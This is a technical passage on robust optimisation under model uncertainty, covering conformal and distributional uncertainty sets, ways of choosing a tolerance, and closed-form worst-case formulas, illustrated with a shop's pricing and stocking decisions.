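Bertsimas and Boucher's rule for the radius is an instance of split conformal prediction, which can put sets around the predictions of any model. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (Chen, Zhou and Zhu, 2026) describes the general form, in which any score for how badly an outcome matches a prediction can replace the loss. The set includes the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

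This probability is an average over cases, so a 90% set might include the outcome on 95% of ordinary days but only 40% of festival days. The probability also holds only for new cases that resemble the old ones, so a set calibrated at prices between 6 and 10 has no guarantee at a price of 12.5. Tulabandhula and Rudin's theorem has the same limit, because their residual band describes cases drawn from the same source as the data. A set of models can at least give a wider range of predictions for cases far from the data.

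The score also determines the set's shape, and sets with the same probability of including the outcome can lead to different decisions. Chen and colleagues used flat-sided sets (polyhedra) and adjusted their sides to minimise the worst-case cost of the resulting decision. They then reset the size on fresh data, because using the same data for both steps can make the set too small. In one synthetic task, the decision was how to divide one unit between two actions with uncertain costs. Averages over 20 runs with a 90% target were:

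| Shape of the set | Area | Worst-case cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 1.13 | 0.148 | 0.015 |
| Ball | 1.05 | 0.178 | 0.034 |
| Polyhedron with the smallest area | 0.59 | 0.129 | 0.049 |
| Polyhedron fitted to the decision | 0.72 | 0.054 | 0.032 |

Fitting the shape to the decision gave a much lower worst-case cost than minimising the area. On real data on building heating and cooling loads, it also gave the lowest worst-case cost of any method with a valid guarantee. But in the synthetic task, the plain box had less than half the regret (the extra cost compared with the best decision) of the fitted shape. A tighter bound on the cost is useful to someone who has to budget for the worst case, but it doesn't mean the decision itself is better.

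### Outcomes outside the set

A 90% set leaves out up to 10% of outcomes, and a pure min-max rule ignores how bad those are. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, argue that this is a mistake for anyone who wants a low expected loss. They let the adversary choose any probability distribution that puts at least 1 − α on the set S. The worst expected loss of action v is then

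$$L(v)=\ell_{\text{in}}(v)+\alpha\,\max\{0,\ \ell_{\text{out}}(v)-\ell_{\text{in}}(v)\}$$

where ℓ<sub>in</sub> and ℓ<sub>out</sub> are the largest losses inside and outside the set. The pure rule uses only the first term.

The main example is treatment after a chest X-ray. In the high-stakes version, doing nothing has a loss of 0 if the patient is healthy and up to 100 if the patient is ill. Further tests have a loss of 6 for a healthy patient and at most 3 for an ill one. Suppose the set contains only "normal". Under the pure rule, doing nothing is best. With α = 0.1, however, doing nothing has a worst expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10, so it is better to order the tests, whose worst expected loss is 6. With α = 0.05, the worst expected loss of doing nothing falls to 5, and doing nothing is best.

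Wang and Dobriban trained an image classifier on a public database of X-rays and averaged their results over 20 random splits of the data. When no mistake had a loss above 10, the two rules performed almost identically on the same standard conformal sets. When the losses for severe mistakes were ten times as large, their rule had lower losses on those sets for α of 0.05 or more. Their full method, which also designs the sets, almost eliminated the worst mistakes, such as leaving an ill patient untreated. The pure rule is still optimal for someone who wants the best result achievable in a fraction 1 − α of cases and doesn't care about the rest.

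Model sets have a similar gap, since their coverage is never complete in practice. A decision-maker could add a similar penalty for models outside the set, but would have to know the worst result under those models, which in a rich model class may be the worst result imaginable.

### Sets of distributions

In distributionally robust optimisation, the decision-maker minimises the highest expected loss over a set of probability distributions for the uncertain quantity. Wang, Glynn and Ye (2013) point out in *Likelihood Robust Optimization for Data-driven Problems* that ordinary robust optimisation is the special case in which each distribution in the set puts all its probability on a single value.

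Older methods often allow every distribution with the same mean and variance as the data. Wang and colleagues instead keep the distributions that make the observed data likely enough. Suppose demand can take n known values and the shop has seen the i-th value N<sub>i</sub> times in N days. Distribution p has the negative log-likelihood −Σ N<sub>i</sub> log p<sub>i</sub>, which is lowest at the observed frequencies p̂<sub>i</sub> = N<sub>i</sub>/N. The excess over this minimum is

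$$\sum_i N_i\log\frac{\hat p_i}{p_i}=N\sum_i\hat p_i\log\frac{\hat p_i}{p_i}=N\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p)$$

KL is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A tolerance of ε in log-likelihood therefore gives a model set containing every distribution whose relative entropy from the observed frequencies is at most ε/N. The observed frequencies are the nominal model, and the set shrinks around them as N grows.

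A stocking example shows how this differs from a set of outcomes. A shop faces demand of 40 or 80, each unit of stock costs 6 and each unit of unmet demand costs 10. The shop has seen each level of demand on 10 of 20 days. If both levels are equally likely, the cheapest choice is to stock 40, at an expected cost of 440, while stocking 80 always costs 480. With a tolerance of 1.92, which gives a confidence level of roughly 95%, the probability of high demand could be from 29% to 71%. At 71%, stocking 40 has an expected cost of 524, so the min-max rule stocks 80.

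After 200 days with the same proportions, the upper limit falls to 57%. The worst expected cost of stocking 40 is then 468, so the rule selects 40 again. A 90% set of outcomes would still contain both demand levels, because each occurs half the time. A min-max rule over outcomes would therefore stock 80 however long the shop collected data. Stocking 80 makes sense if one shortage would ruin the shop, but if the shop only wants low costs over many days, it needlessly adds an average of 40 a day to them.

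Wang and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 simulated demands, with a cost of $1 for each unit of shortage or surplus. For a skewed demand distribution, the best order was 35 units. Using the observed frequencies directly gave an order of 37, which cost 0.2% more than the optimum. The likelihood set gave 46 and cost 3.5% more, while the set based only on mean and variance gave 50 and cost 6.2% more. Under the least favourable distribution in the likelihood set, ordering 37 cost 3.8% more than ordering 46. With a symmetric distribution, all the methods came within 1% of the optimum. The likelihood set made better use of the data than the older mean-and-variance set, but the shop hardly needed protection when it had 1,000 observations from an unchanging distribution.

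The method requires a list of possible values, and the choice of list affects the answer much as the choice of model class does. If demand is continuous, a limit on the likelihood restricts the probability density only at the observed points, which in effect restricts nothing. In that case, Wang and colleagues use a band around the cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that demand is at most a given level.

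A set of distributions is most useful when costs are not linear in the uncertain quantity, as when a shop decides how much to stock. Bertsimas and colleagues show that if a constraint is linear in that quantity, the set of distributions reduces to an ordinary uncertainty set of possible means. If demand also depends on the weather, the shop can use a set of models that each predict a distribution of demand from the forecast.

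| What the adversary chooses | What the guarantee covers | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| A parameter value from a set that the user specifies | The constraint, for every value in the set | The limits are known from physics or contracts, and data are scarce |
| A model with nearly the lowest training loss | The expected result, if a model in the set is right | Decisions repeat, and well-fitting models disagree about the action |
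| A model, plus a residual within a band | The constraint on actual outcomes, with probability at least (1 − δ)(1 − δ<sub>e</sub>)<sup>m</sup> for cases like those in the data | The constraint must hold on a particular occasion, and a credible band is available |
| An outcome near one model's prediction | The actual outcome, in at least a fraction 1 − α of cases like those used for calibration | Fresh data are available, and the action doesn't change the outcome |
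| A distribution close to the observed frequencies | The expected cost, if the true distribution is in the set | Decisions repeat, costs are not linear, and the possible values are known |

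## How large a tolerance to allow

A tolerance of 10 put the lines 92 − 3p and 108 − 5p on the edge of the shop's model set. That tolerance was arbitrary and small. If true demand is a straight line and sales scatter normally around it with a variance of 15, the set has only a 28% chance of containing the true line. Analysts usually choose a coverage, such as 95%, and then calculate how much extra loss the set must allow to reach it. The result depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about the data.

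### Normal noise

The nominal line fits the observations better than any other line does, including the true one. The question is how much worse the true line is likely to fit. If the model is linear with d coefficients and the noise is independent and normal with variance σ², the excess loss of the true model f* follows a scaled chi-squared distribution:

$$\frac{\mathcal E(f^*)-\beta}{\sigma^2}\;\sim\;\chi^2_d$$

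A chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom is the sum of d squared standard normal variables. For two coefficients it stays below 5.99 in 95% of samples, so the shop needs a tolerance of 5.99 × 15, or about 90.

Goldfarb and Iyengar used confidence regions of this kind in *Robust portfolio selection problems*. Tulabandhula and Rudin explain the reasoning, which treats the past inputs (here, the prices) as fixed, so the only randomness is the noise in the outcomes. The fitted coefficients then have a normal distribution centred on the true ones, with a covariance that depends only on the inputs and σ². The squared distance between the fitted and true coefficients, measured in units of that covariance, has a chi-squared distribution. For squared error, this squared distance equals the excess loss divided by σ², so the set is an ellipsoid around the nominal model.

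Most shops would not know the variance of their sales. The shop could estimate it by dividing its training loss of 44 by 3, the number of observations minus the number of coefficients, which gives 14.7. But an estimate with so small a divisor is imprecise, and allowing for this means replacing the chi-squared distribution with the F distribution, which raises the tolerance from 90 to 280. With 100 observations and the same estimated variance, the correction would add only about 3%.

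The required tolerance on the total loss does not grow with the amount of data, and is about 90 for both five observations and 5,000. The set of models consistent with the data still shrinks as observations are added, because a given error in the slope then adds more to the total loss.

If the tolerance is a percentage of the lowest loss, its coverage depends on the number of observations. For the shop, 5% of the lowest loss is 2.2, which gives a coverage of 7%. With 10,000 observations, the lowest loss would be about 150,000, and 5% of it would be more than 80 times the tolerance needed. For a line with two coefficients, 5% gives a coverage of 95% only at around 120 observations. The limits of 3% and 5% in the studies of decision trees and neural networks are therefore conventions that don't correspond to any particular coverage.

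Tulabandhula and Rudin stress that this construction relies heavily on the assumptions of normal noise and a linear form. The normal assumption matters less in large samples, because averages of many independent errors are close to normal. Dependence between observations is a more serious problem. If a festival raises sales for a whole week, those seven days of data carry less information than seven independent days, so a tolerance of 90 is too small.

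### A price chosen from the data

If the shop cares about only one price, it doesn't need a set that covers the whole line. Suppose it decided before seeing any data that it would charge 12.5. Then only predicted demand at 12.5 matters. This is a single number, so the relevant distribution has one degree of freedom. Its 95% point is 3.84, and the tolerance falls to 3.84 × 15, or about 58. A set of this size contains the true line in only 85% of samples. In about another 10%, the true line is outside the set, but its demand at 12.5 is still within the range predicted by the lines in the set.

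The shop can't use this smaller figure for the max-min price without further argument, because it chooses that price by looking at the data. In the earlier example, three options are each worth zero and their estimates have standard normal errors. Subtracting 1.645 from any one estimate gives a lower limit that is too high only 5% of the time. But if a decision-maker picks the option with the highest lower limit, that limit is too high whenever any of the three is, which happens in 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, of cases.

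The shop's problem is milder because its errors at different prices all come from the same two coefficients, which gives it fewer independent chances to be misled. With a tolerance of 58, the predicted range contains true demand at every price at once in 85% of samples, so coverage at the chosen price is at least 85%, however the shop chooses it. A tolerance of 90 raises this figure to 95% and lowers the max-min price to about 9.4, which is within the range of prices the shop has tried.

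With plenty of data the distinction fades, because the optimised price settles near one value and the shop is in almost the same position as if it had fixed the price beforehand. Five observations are too few to rely on this.

### Bounds that do not need normal noise

Learning theory, the branch of statistics that studies how well a fitted model will predict new cases, has formulas for the tolerance. They work for any distribution of the data, as long as the cases are independent draws from one source and the loss on a single case never exceeds a known bound M. They use the average loss per case instead of the total.

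The simplest version applies to a class with a finite number K of models. Tulabandhula and Rudin show that the set has a coverage of at least 1 − δ if

$$\epsilon=M\sqrt{\frac{\ln K+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The first term in ε allows for the nominal model having an unusually low loss on this sample, and the second allows for the best-in-class model having an unusually high one. The first term is larger because the nominal model is whichever of the K models had the lowest loss on the sample, so the term must be large enough to cover all K models at once. On unlimited data, the best-in-class model's loss would be no higher than the nominal model's. So if neither deviation exceeds its term, the best-in-class model's loss on the sample is at most ε above the nominal model's.

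For 1,000 models, a loss between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, the tolerance is 0.116 with 1,000 cases and 0.0116 with 100,000, so a hundred times as much data reduces it by a factor of ten. The number of models matters much less. With 1,000 cases, going from 1,000 models to a million raises the tolerance only from 0.116 to 0.137.

Most classes are infinite, so K needs a replacement. Tulabandhula and Rudin use the empirical Rademacher average, which measures how easily a class can fit pure noise. Toss a coin for each past case, and write σ<sub>i</sub> = 1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then search the class for the model whose losses ℓ<sub>i</sub>(f) line up best with the coin tosses, and average the result over all possible tosses:

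$$\mathcal R_S=\mathbb E_\sigma\left[\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\ell_i(f)\right|\right]$$

This amounts to splitting the data at random into two groups and asking how differently one model can perform on them. A single model with a loss of 1 on every case has a Rademacher average of about 0.8/√n, or 0.025 for 1,000 cases. For a class so flexible that some model matches any pattern of zeros and ones in the losses, the average is at least a half however much data there is. The tolerance is

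$$\epsilon=2\mathcal R_S+4M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For the very flexible class, the first term alone makes the tolerance at least 1, the highest possible loss, so the set contains every model in the class and the guarantee is useless. For linear models with bounded inputs and coefficients, the Rademacher average falls in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves the tolerance.

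The tolerance is large even for simple classes. Suppose the shop has 1,000 independent sales records and knows that no model in its class misses by more than 30 units, so that M is 900. The second term alone is 163, while the average loss of a good model is about 15. The set would include models with a typical miss of 13 units. If the noise were normal with a known variance, the shop would need a tolerance on the average loss of only 90/1,000, or 0.09. (The shop could not assume both normal noise and a 30-unit limit on misses, because normal noise has no upper bound.) The first tolerance is much larger because it comes from a bound that has to hold for every distribution.

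Tulabandhula and Rudin advise against using their bounds literally. They value such bounds for showing which quantities matter and how they scale, and they point out that support vector machines, a standard classification method, do not minimise the bounds that motivated them. They recommend keeping the form of the set, replacing the Rademacher term with a sensible choice of parameters, and trying several sizes to see how the decision changes. This is reasonable, but an analyst who replaces 163 with 5 no longer has a theorem guaranteeing the set's 95% coverage.

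Tulabandhula and Rudin also mention a tolerance that differs between models. In classification, an analyst can use a prior distribution that gives more weight to models that seem plausible, and allow those models a higher loss. A simple rule that fits slightly worse could then stay in the set while an odd one with the same loss drops out. This would address the complaint that the worst case in a rich class is often a bizarre model, but they have no coverage guarantee for this kind of tolerance.

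### Why squared loss can allow a smaller tolerance

Cristian and colleagues prove a bound that shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/N for N cases. Their tolerance is

$$\epsilon_N=\frac8N\ln\frac{|\mathcal N_\gamma|}{\delta}+3L\gamma+\Delta$$

The covering number |𝒩<sub>γ</sub>| replaces K. It is the smallest number of models such that every model in the class lies within distance γ of one of them. For example, the ten slopes −9.5, −8.5, …, −0.5 cover all slopes from −10 to 0 to within 0.5. The term 3Lγ accounts for the error from this rounding, where L (M in the paper) limits how fast predictions change with the coefficients. Δ allows for the possibility that the class cannot represent the true relation.

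A finer covering reduces the rounding term but increases the number of models. The tolerance depends on that number only through its logarithm, so the analyst can use a very fine covering. With γ = 1/N, the tolerance for a linear model with d coefficients shrinks roughly as d ln(N)/N, in line with the paper's corollary. (The proof of the corollary has γ = 1/ln N, apparently a slip, since the rounding term would then barely shrink.) With ten coefficients and L = 1, the tolerance is about 0.6 for 1,000 cases and 0.01 for 100,000.

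Cristian and colleagues define their loss as a total over all cases, but the proof in their appendix divides by N, so the formula applies to the average loss. A finite class requires no rounding. If the class contains the true model, the two bounds compare as follows, again with 1,000 models, δ = 0.05 and costs between 0 and 1.

| Bound | Average loss, 1,000 cases | Average loss, 100,000 cases | Total loss, 1,000 cases | Total loss, 100,000 cases |
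|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulabandhula and Rudin | 0.116 | 0.0116 | 116 | 1,157 |
| Cristian and colleagues | 0.079 | 0.0008 | 79 | 79 |

In terms of total loss, the second bound stays constant as data accumulate, like the chi-squared tolerance. But the first bound is smaller below about 470 cases.

The faster rate comes from comparing each model with the truth on the same cases. The same noise affects both losses, so for similar models most of it cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. The first bound ignores this cancellation. Let D be the average squared gap between the costs that a model predicts and the true expected costs. With squared loss, the model's expected loss exceeds the truth's by exactly D per case, and the variance of the difference is at most 4D. Over N cases, the model's total loss therefore exceeds the truth's by ND on average, with a standard deviation of at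 most 2√(ND). If D is 0.01, the average excess after 1,000 cases is 10, with a standard deviation of up to 6.3, and after 10,000 cases it is 100, with a standard deviation of up to 20. A model will almost never have a lower total loss than the truth by chance unless it is close to the truth, and then its loss can be only slightly lower.

Counts of misclassified cases, which PRAXIS uses for its decision trees, do not generally have this link between the size of the lead and the size of the fluctuations. For these counts, the slower rate may be the best available.

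The proof also covers data from a manager who changes prices in response to earlier sales, for example by cutting the price after every slow week. Such data violate the assumption of independent cases in Tulabandhula and Rudin's bounds.

The weak point is Δ, which the theorem defines as the error of the best model in the class. That error seems to include the noise in the outcomes, which doesn't shrink, so a tolerance that included it would never approach zero. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the class contains the ideal function, and it doesn't use Δ. It therefore establishes the 1/N rate only under that assumption. If the class doesn't contain the ideal function, the analyst would have to add an allowance of unknown size.

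### Held-out cases and resampling

An analyst can use held-out cases instead of a formula to choose the size of a set, as Bertsimas and Boucher do for their sets of outcomes. Hong, Huang and Lam (2021) use a stricter version in *Learning-Based Robust Optimization*. They use the first part of the data to choose the shape of a set of outcomes, such as an ellipsoid. They then calculate how large the set would have to be to include each case in the second part, and sort these sizes.

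Suppose the set should contain at least a fraction 1 − α of all outcomes, with confidence 1 − δ. The analyst takes the i-th smallest size, where i is the lowest rank that satisfies

$$\sum_{k=0}^{i-1}\binom{n_2}{k}(1-\alpha)^k\alpha^{\,n_2-k}\ge 1-\delta$$

and n<sub>2</sub> is the number of cases in the second part. The sum is the probability that fewer than i of the cases fall inside a set that contains exactly 1 − α of outcomes. With α = δ = 0.05, the analyst needs at least 59 held-out cases, and with exactly 59 must take the largest size. These numbers don't depend on how many uncertain quantities or decisions the problem has.

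With 99 held-out cases and a target of 90%, the rule of Hong and colleagues takes the 95th smallest size, whereas the conformal rule of Bertsimas and Boucher takes the 90th. Hong and colleagues use a larger size because they want 95% confidence that the set from this particular sample is large enough. The conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration samples the analyst might have drawn.

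Neither rule sets the tolerance for a set of models. Nobody observes the best-in-class model, so held-out data can't show directly whether the set contains it. Calibrating the combined range of Tulabandhula and Rudin, which adds a residual band to the models' predictions, probably wouldn't settle the tolerance either. A band of 10 units already includes 99% of the shop's scatter around the true line, so it would hide small errors in the line, and even a set with zero tolerance would probably pass a test at familiar prices. Comparing averages over many days at the same price would detect smaller errors, but only at familiar prices.

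The bootstrap uses the data again instead of setting some aside. The analyst draws n cases at random from the n past cases, with replacement, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all. Repeating this gives thousands of artificial data sets. Bertsimas and Van Parys (2017), in *Bootstrap Robust Prescriptive Analytics*, use these to define disappointment: a decision disappoints on a resample if it costs more there than the analyst had budgeted for. Their set contains every reweighting of the past cases whose relative entropy from equal weights is at most r. For decisions based on a weighted average of similar past cases, they prove that the chance of disappointment is at most e<sup>−nr</sup>. To keep it below b, the analyst therefore sets

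$$r=\frac1n\ln\frac1b$$

With b = 0.05, the tolerance is 3.0/n. In a simulated stocking problem where demand depended on the weekday and the temperature, the nominal rule disappointed on about half of 20,000 resamples, while the robust rule stayed within the bound.

Bertsimas and Van Parys caution that good results on resamples carry over to new cases only if the resamples look like new cases. The guarantee is also relative to how the nominal method estimates costs, so if that method is poor, robustness won't fix it. Resampling only repeats past cases, so the resamples never include a price that hasn't been tried.

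An analyst can adapt the idea to a set of models by refitting the model to each resample and recording how far its loss on the original data is above the minimum. The value that 95% of these differences stay below is an approximate tolerance for 95% coverage. This method doesn't assume normal noise, but it needs many more than five observations. For a shop with a few hundred, it seems a better starting point than the learning-theory bounds. Zhu and colleagues avoid choosing a tolerance by fixing a cost target.

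### Protecting a decision without containing the truth

All the coverage formulas aim for a set that contains the true model, which is sufficient to protect the decision but not necessary. Suppose true demand is 110 − 4p. This line's loss is 500 above the minimum, so it is far outside even the largest set for 95% coverage. But it predicts ten more sales than the nominal line at every price, so the shop would earn more than its guaranteed revenue whatever it charged.

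Hong and colleagues make the same point about sets of outcomes and use it in a second version of their method. They first solve the problem with an ordinary set. They then build a new set from the outcomes under which this first decision meets the constraint, adjust the set's size using the held-out data, and solve again. If the first decision already met the constraint on the held-out data with the required confidence, the second decision is at least as good.

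Gupta (2015), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, uses Bayesian statistics to work out how much smaller a set could be if it only had to protect the decision. Bayesian statistics starts from a prior distribution over the unknown parameters and updates it with the data to get a posterior distribution. Gupta requires that, for each action the robust problem allows, the constraint holds with posterior probability of at least 95%.

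When a constraint is linear in the parameters, each action divides the possible parameter values along a straight boundary, and the constraint holds on one side. The set is large enough if every boundary that just touches it leaves at least 95% of the posterior probability on the safe side. A set that itself contains 95% of the probability is larger than necessary, because the safe side also includes parameter values outside the set. The shop's revenue at a given price is linear in the line's two coefficients, so this rule applies. With a flat prior and a known variance, a tolerance of 90 gives a 99.3% posterior probability that revenue at any given price is at least the guaranteed value. A tolerance of 1.645² × 15, or about 41, is enough for 95%.

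The difference grows with the number of parameters. This table gives tolerances for a linear model with a flat prior, as multiples of the noise variance.

| Coefficients | Tolerance to contain the truth, 95% | Tolerance to protect each action, 95% | Probability that the smaller set contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.99 | 2.71 | 74% |
| 5 | 11.07 | 2.71 | 25% |
| 10 | 18.31 | 2.71 | 1.2% |
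| 20 | 31.41 | 2.71 | 0.0002% |

With 20 coefficients, the smaller set almost certainly excludes their true values, but it still protects each action. In many dimensions, nearly all the probability lies some distance from the centre, but it is spread over so many directions that little of it lies in the one direction that would make a particular action turn out badly.

Gupta proves that, as data accumulate, this is essentially the smallest convex set that meets his requirement. The result covers other models too, because the posterior usually becomes approximately normal. With limited data the ideal set may not exist, so he offers slightly larger substitutes. If demand can take a known list of values, one substitute contains every distribution whose relative entropy from the posterior mean is at most about ln(1/δ)/n. At the 95% level this limit is 3.0/n, which matches the radius in the bootstrap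 method. A set that contains the true distribution with 95% probability needs a limit of about 15.7/n if demand can take 21 values. With only two possible values it needs 1.92/n, which makes it smaller than the substitute.

A cruder substitute for the ideal set needs only the posterior mean and covariance. At the 95% level it is 2.65 times as wide as the ideal set, so there must be more than ten parameters for it to improve on a set that contains the truth.

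These savings depend on the constraint being linear or concave in the unknown parameters. Expected cost is linear in the probabilities of different demand levels, so a stocking decision based on a set of distributions meets this condition. Gupta shows that if the set must also protect against even one particular convex quadratic function, it has to be about as large as a set that contains the truth. Roughly, if errors in many directions all harm a decision at once, spreading them out doesn't help. A plan that incurs a penalty for every forecast error, high or low, across 20 products probably has this problem.

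Gupta's approach also appears to let the shop use the smaller tolerance for a price chosen from the data, because a Bayesian takes the data as given and treats the optimised price like any other fixed number. But this depends partly on the prior. In the example of three equally good options, the highest lower limit was too high 14% of the time. A flat prior gives almost no weight to the possibility that the three options are nearly equal, which is when selection misleads. A decision-maker who expects the options to be close should use a prior that reflects this, which will move the estimates towards each other.

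Gupta illustrates the two kinds of guarantee with a manager who stocks many products. Under an ordinary 95% guarantee, the manager can expect the constraint to fail for at most 5% of products that have the same true demand but whose sales records differ by chance. The Bayesian guarantee applies to products with the same sales record but different true demand. Gupta also proves that, with enough data, decisions based on his smaller sets often satisfy the ordinary guarantee too. His experiments with real and simulated portfolios support this for moderate amounts of data.

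There is a good case for the smaller tolerance when the analyst trusts the model class and is making a single decision with a linear cost. The larger one makes more sense if several departments will use the same set for different decisions and want all of the guarantees to hold together. It also gives some accidental protection if the model class is wrong. Suppose true demand bends downwards above a price of 10. At a price of 12.5, the floor on demand is 35.9 units with a tolerance of 90 and 40.4 units with a tolerance of 41, but neither floor is calculated to allow for the bend.

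## Computing the worst case and the best action against it

With a tolerance of 90, the shop's model set contains infinitely many lines, and the least favourable one differs from price to price. Cristian and colleagues split the min-max rule into two searches. The inner problem fixes an action v and looks for the model in the set that predicts the highest cost for it:

$$G(v)=\max_{f\in\mathcal U_\epsilon}c\big(v,f(v)\big)$$

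The outer problem is to find the action with the lowest G(v). The difficulty of the inner problem depends on the model class. A formula solves it for straight lines, but neural networks require a search that may miss the worst model.

### A formula for linear models

Let θ be the coefficients of a linear model, θ̂ those of the nominal model, and x the inputs for the case at hand. For the shop, x consists of a one and the price. Let X be the table of past inputs, with one row for each observation. If the training loss is squared error, every linear model has a loss of

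$$\mathcal E(\theta)=\beta+(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top X^\top X\,(\theta-\hat\theta)$$

The cross term is zero because the nominal model's errors are uncorrelated with the inputs, so the model set is an ellipsoid centred on θ̂.

To find the lowest prediction in the set, rescale the coefficients so that the ellipsoid becomes a ball. With u = (XᵀX)<sup>1/2</sup>(θ − θ̂), a model is in the set if the length of u is at most √ε. Its prediction is xᵀθ̂ + ξᵀu, where ξ = (XᵀX)<sup>−1/2</sup>x. On a ball, this expression is lowest at the point directly opposite ξ, where the second term equals −√ε times the length of ξ. Hence

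$$\min_{\theta\in\mathcal U_\epsilon}x^\top\theta=x^\top\hat\theta-\sqrt{\epsilon\,x^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x}$$

If the shop measures prices from their average of 8, XᵀX has 5 and 10 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The 5 is the number of observations, and the 10 is the sum of the squared distances of the prices from 8. With a tolerance of 90, the guaranteed revenue at price p is

$$p\left(100-4p-\sqrt{18+9(p-8)^2}\right)$$

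| Price | Fitted demand | Penalty | Least favourable line | Guaranteed revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 76 | 7.3 | 77.96 − 1.55p | 412 |
| 8 | 68 | 4.2 | 95.76 − 4.00p | 510 |
| 9.35 | 62.6 | 5.9 | 113.50 − 6.07p | 530 |
| 10 | 60 | 7.3 | 117.15 − 6.45p | 527 |
| 12.5 | 50 | 14.2 | 121.62 − 6.86p | 448 |

The robust price is about 9.35, which guarantees revenue of about 530. The nominal price of 12.5 guarantees only 448, but would earn the shop about 40 more than the robust price if the nominal line were right.

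The penalty grows with distance from the data because a line can be wrong in its slope as well as its level. An error in level shifts demand by the same amount at every price, and the tolerance allows at most √18, or 4.2 units. An error in slope can be as large as 3 units of demand per unit of price. It has no effect at the average price of 8, but its effect grows in proportion to the distance from 8. A line can't have the largest error of both kinds, since either one alone uses up the whole tolerance, so the penalty at each price is the square root of the sum of the squares of their largest effects there. Most of the penalty comes from the level near 8 and from the slope far from 8, where it rises by almost 3 units of demand for each further unit of price.

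The shop can also use the formula to work out which new data would help before collecting them. Suppose the shop knows the noise variance, so that the tolerance stays at 90. A second sale at each of the five old prices would cut the penalty at 12.5 from 14.2 to 10.0, while a single sale at 12.5 would cut it to 7.9.

### The same formula for loan applicants

Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, use this formula for algorithmic recourse, which means telling people rejected by a model what they could change to be accepted. A lender may retrain its model before a rejected applicant applies again, so *ElliCE* looks for the smallest change that every model in the set would accept. The application x takes the place of the price, and its lowest score under any model in the set must reach the lender's threshold. The formula in *ElliCE* has 2ε where the shop's has ε, because the paper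 defines the ellipsoid with a factor of one half.

Solving the inner problem with a formula saves a lot of time. On home-equity credit data, the method took 1.8 seconds, while a rival method that uses integer programming to guard against bounded changes in a network's weights took 242 seconds.

For yes-or-no outcomes such as default, the usual loss is logistic and the set is no longer an exact ellipsoid. Turbal and colleagues approximate it using the curvature of the loss at its minimum. Suppose 2 of 20 borrowers have defaulted, and the set contains every default rate whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the highest. The exact set runs from 1.7% to 27.8%, while the approximation, on the log-odds scale that logistic regression uses, runs from 2.5% to 32.4%. Using the approximation would make a lender who fears a high default rate too cautious, and anyone who would lose money if the rate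 were low not cautious enough.

For neural networks, the method freezes every layer except the last and applies the formula to the last layer's weights. This covers only some of the networks that fit the data, since others may differ in their earlier layers.

### Turning the inner problem into a constraint

Zhu and colleagues solve the inner and outer problems together for a wider range of models. They require the training loss to be convex in the coefficients and the cost of each action to be concave in them. A linear cost meets the second condition.

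Their method uses two functions of a vector ν, which has one entry for each coefficient. The support function measures how far the model set extends in the direction ν. The concave conjugate measures how far the plane νᵀθ can drop before it touches the graph of the cost:

$$\delta^*(\nu)=\max_{\theta\in\mathcal U_\epsilon}\nu^\top\theta,\qquad c_*(v,\nu)=\min_\theta\big\{\nu^\top\theta-c(v,\theta)\big\}$$

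It follows from the definition of the conjugate that c(v, θ) is at most νᵀθ − c<sub>*</sub>(v, ν) for every θ. Taking the maximum over the model set gives

$$\max_{\theta\in\mathcal U_\epsilon}c(v,\theta)\;\le\;\delta^*(\nu)-c_*(v,\nu)$$

Every ν therefore gives an upper limit on the worst cost. By Fenchel duality, the best ν makes this limit exact under mild conditions. Requiring the cost to be at most t for infinitely many models then becomes a single constraint that some ν must make the right-hand side at most t. A standard solver can choose ν and the action at the same time. *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026) notes that the two functions can be computed independently, so an analyst who changes the training loss doesn't have to rework the cost.

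For squared error, the support function that Zhu and colleagues derive amounts to a search for weights on the past observations. Choose weights w that add up to one and make the weighted average of past prices equal to p. Any line's prediction at p is then the weighted sum of its predictions at the past prices, which equals the weighted sum of actual sales minus the weighted sum of the line's errors. The errors of a line in the set have a total length, the square root of their summed squares, of at most √(β + ε). So if z is the list of past sales, every line in the set satisfies

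$$\text{demand at }p\;\ge\;w^\top z-\sqrt{\beta+\epsilon}\;\lVert w\rVert$$

For the shop, √(β + ε) is √134, or 11.6. At a price of 12.5, the weights −0.7, −0.25, 0.2, 0.65 and 1.1 meet both conditions. Their weighted sum of sales is 50 and their length is 1.49, so demand is at least 32.7. The best weights, roughly −0.07, −1.04, 0.04, 0.81 and 1.26, raise this lower bound to just under 36, which matches the formula. A solver that stopped early at the first set of weights would give a guaranteed revenue of 409 instead of 448. The lower guarantee still holds, because an unfinished search over weights can only make the guarantee too cautious.

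Zhu and colleagues also cover normal likelihoods. In linear regression with an unknown noise variance, the average log-likelihood falls with the logarithm of the squared error. A tolerance of r in average log-likelihood gives the same set of lines as a tolerance of β(e<sup>2r</sup> − 1) in squared error, so the shop's 90 corresponds to an r of about 0.56. For the average returns of several assets, they get a closed form. If μ̂ and Σ̂ are the estimated means and covariances, the lowest average return that the set allows for portfolio v is

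$$\hat\mu^\top v-\sqrt{e^{2r}-1}\,\sqrt{v^\top\hat\Sigma v}$$

With r = 0.02, the investor subtracts about a fifth of the portfolio's standard deviation from its estimated return. Poisson and logistic likelihoods lead to constraints with exponentials, which are harder for solvers. Zhu and colleagues approximate these constraints with simpler ones.

One of their examples is a shop that chooses a price and a stock level together. The price multiplies the unknown coefficients, so they solve a separate problem for each price on a list and keep the best result. The shop plans for average demand as if it were certain, so the guarantee doesn't account for day-to-day variation in demand.

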